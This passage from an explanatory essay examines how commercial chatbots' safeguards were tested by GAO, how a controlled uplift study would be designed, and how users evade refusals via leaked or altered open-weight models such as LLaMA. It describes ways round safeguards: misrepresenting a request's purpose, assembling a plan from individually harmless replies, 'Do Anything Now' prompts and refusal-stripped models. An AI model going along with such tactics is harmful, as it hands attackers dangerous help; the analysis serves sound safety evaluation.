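The objection doesn't affect GAO's other finding, that the safeguards failed, because testing them doesn't require a control group. Anthropic said it couldn't verify GAO's results, but accepted that a determined tester can get harmful content by misrepresenting the purpose of a request. The missing control group leaves the size of the difference unknown, but it doesn't show that a search engine would have worked equally well.

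The test has other limits as a comparison of the companies. According to ABC News' *AI models used to plan 'viable' attack plots in test despite safeguards* (2026), GAO investigators tested each chatbot only once and gave two of them a different scenario from the other two. SpaceXAI, which makes Grok, pointed out that GAO had used a paid American account, a type the company considers less risky and moderates under different rules. All four companies said their products had improved since the test.

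One company discussed more than 300 of the prompts with GAO. According to FedScoop's *Claude, ChatGPT, Gemini, and Grok produced viable terror plans in test* (2026), the company classed about a third of the replies as harmless answers, a third as refusals and a third as steering the investigators towards something safer. This breakdown includes no harmful replies, but GAO's Kevin Walsh said the investigators got the information they wanted. Both accounts could be accurate if the investigators assembled the plan from answers that each looked harmless. Someone grading each reply separately would then have recorded no successes.

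#### A test with a proper control

To measure uplift, researchers would randomly divide people with similar skills into groups and give everyone the same task and the same amount of time. One group would use books and an ordinary search engine, and another would use those plus a commercial chatbot. The researchers would have to switch off any AI-written summaries in the search engine, or the first group would have a chatbot too. Experts would then mark the results without knowing which group had produced them.

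Suppose the experts judge 60% of the chatbot group's work adequate and 50% of the other group's. The chatbot has added 10 percentage points, although it would also be true to report that 60% of its users succeeded. With 20 people in each group, that difference would be two people, which could easily be chance. The researchers would need nearly 400 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a real difference of that size by the usual statistical standard. GAO's four tests were too few to measure such a difference, even with a control.

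A third group should use an open-weight model that someone has altered not to refuse. Comparing this group with the search group would show what language models add, and comparing it with the commercial group would show how much help the company's safeguards withhold from a user who knows about unrestricted models.

For propaganda, researchers would measure the effect on readers. They could adapt the design of *How AI Writing Assistance Distorts Perceptions of AI Users and Their Opinions* (2026), in which 7,996 readers each saw five paragraphs and rated their position on a political proposition from 0 to 100 before and after each one. People wrote two of the paragraphs, two were AI versions, and the fifth was about something unrelated, such as coral reefs or lighthouses. The unrelated paragraph shows how much people's answers change just because they are asked twice.

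Using real hate speech in such an experiment would expose thousands of people to it. A safer version could have writers attack an invented group, but readers would have no existing prejudice against it, so the results might understate the effect of real hate speech.

### When a refused user goes elsewhere

Refusals prevent less harm if people can easily get the same text from another model. In 2023, far-right users quickly gained access to one. According to Siegel, Meta released its language model LLaMA on 24 February only to approved members of the AI community. About a week later, somebody posted a link on 4chan that let anyone download it.

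The model was complicated to set up, so users wrote guides. Within two weeks of the leak, they were posting conversations in which altered versions of the model repeated antisemitic conspiracy theories. Others made characters based on insulting stereotypes of black or left-wing people. Meta asked for the link to be removed, but customised copies kept circulating.

Siegel relied on what users posted, mainly screenshots, so his account shows that people made these chatbots but not how many used them. Some users said they had bypassed LLaMA's safety features. They probably had little to bypass, because Meta hadn't yet given the model the kind of refusal training it later gave Llama 2. By June 2023, Siegel had also found altered models that never refused and that anyone could download, so later users didn't need to alter a model themselves.

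Much less is known about how people use altered models today. The makers of downloadable models can't see what happens on other people's computers, and a count of downloads would include the novelists, researchers and hobbyists who want a model that doesn't refuse. The repeat of HateBench showed that some downloadable models readily write hate speech even without alteration. Nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much online hate speech comes from downloadable models, altered or not.

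The value of refusals depends on what people do after being refused. For example, a chatbot might refuse 1,000 people who want a racist essay. If 600 give up, 250 write it themselves and 150 get it from a downloaded model, the refusals have prevented 600 essays. If only 50 give up, the refusals have prevented 50, although the company's refusal rate is the same.

Those shares surely differ between kinds of user. The 4chan users who shared guides to LLaMA wanted an unrestricted model enough to spend days on it, so a refusal from ChatGPT would hardly have stopped them. Someone who types a hateful request after an argument may not know that downloadable models exist, and may calm down before installing one. WildChat users tried "Do Anything Now" only a few times per person, which suggests that many lose interest quickly, though some may have stopped because they got what they wanted.

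Commercial chatbots also leave a record. In GAO's test, one of them locked the investigators' account only after it had provided the plan. With a real attacker, the company might still have had time to alert the police. That advantage is lost if the user switches to a downloaded model, because the police can read those conversations only if they find and seize his computer.
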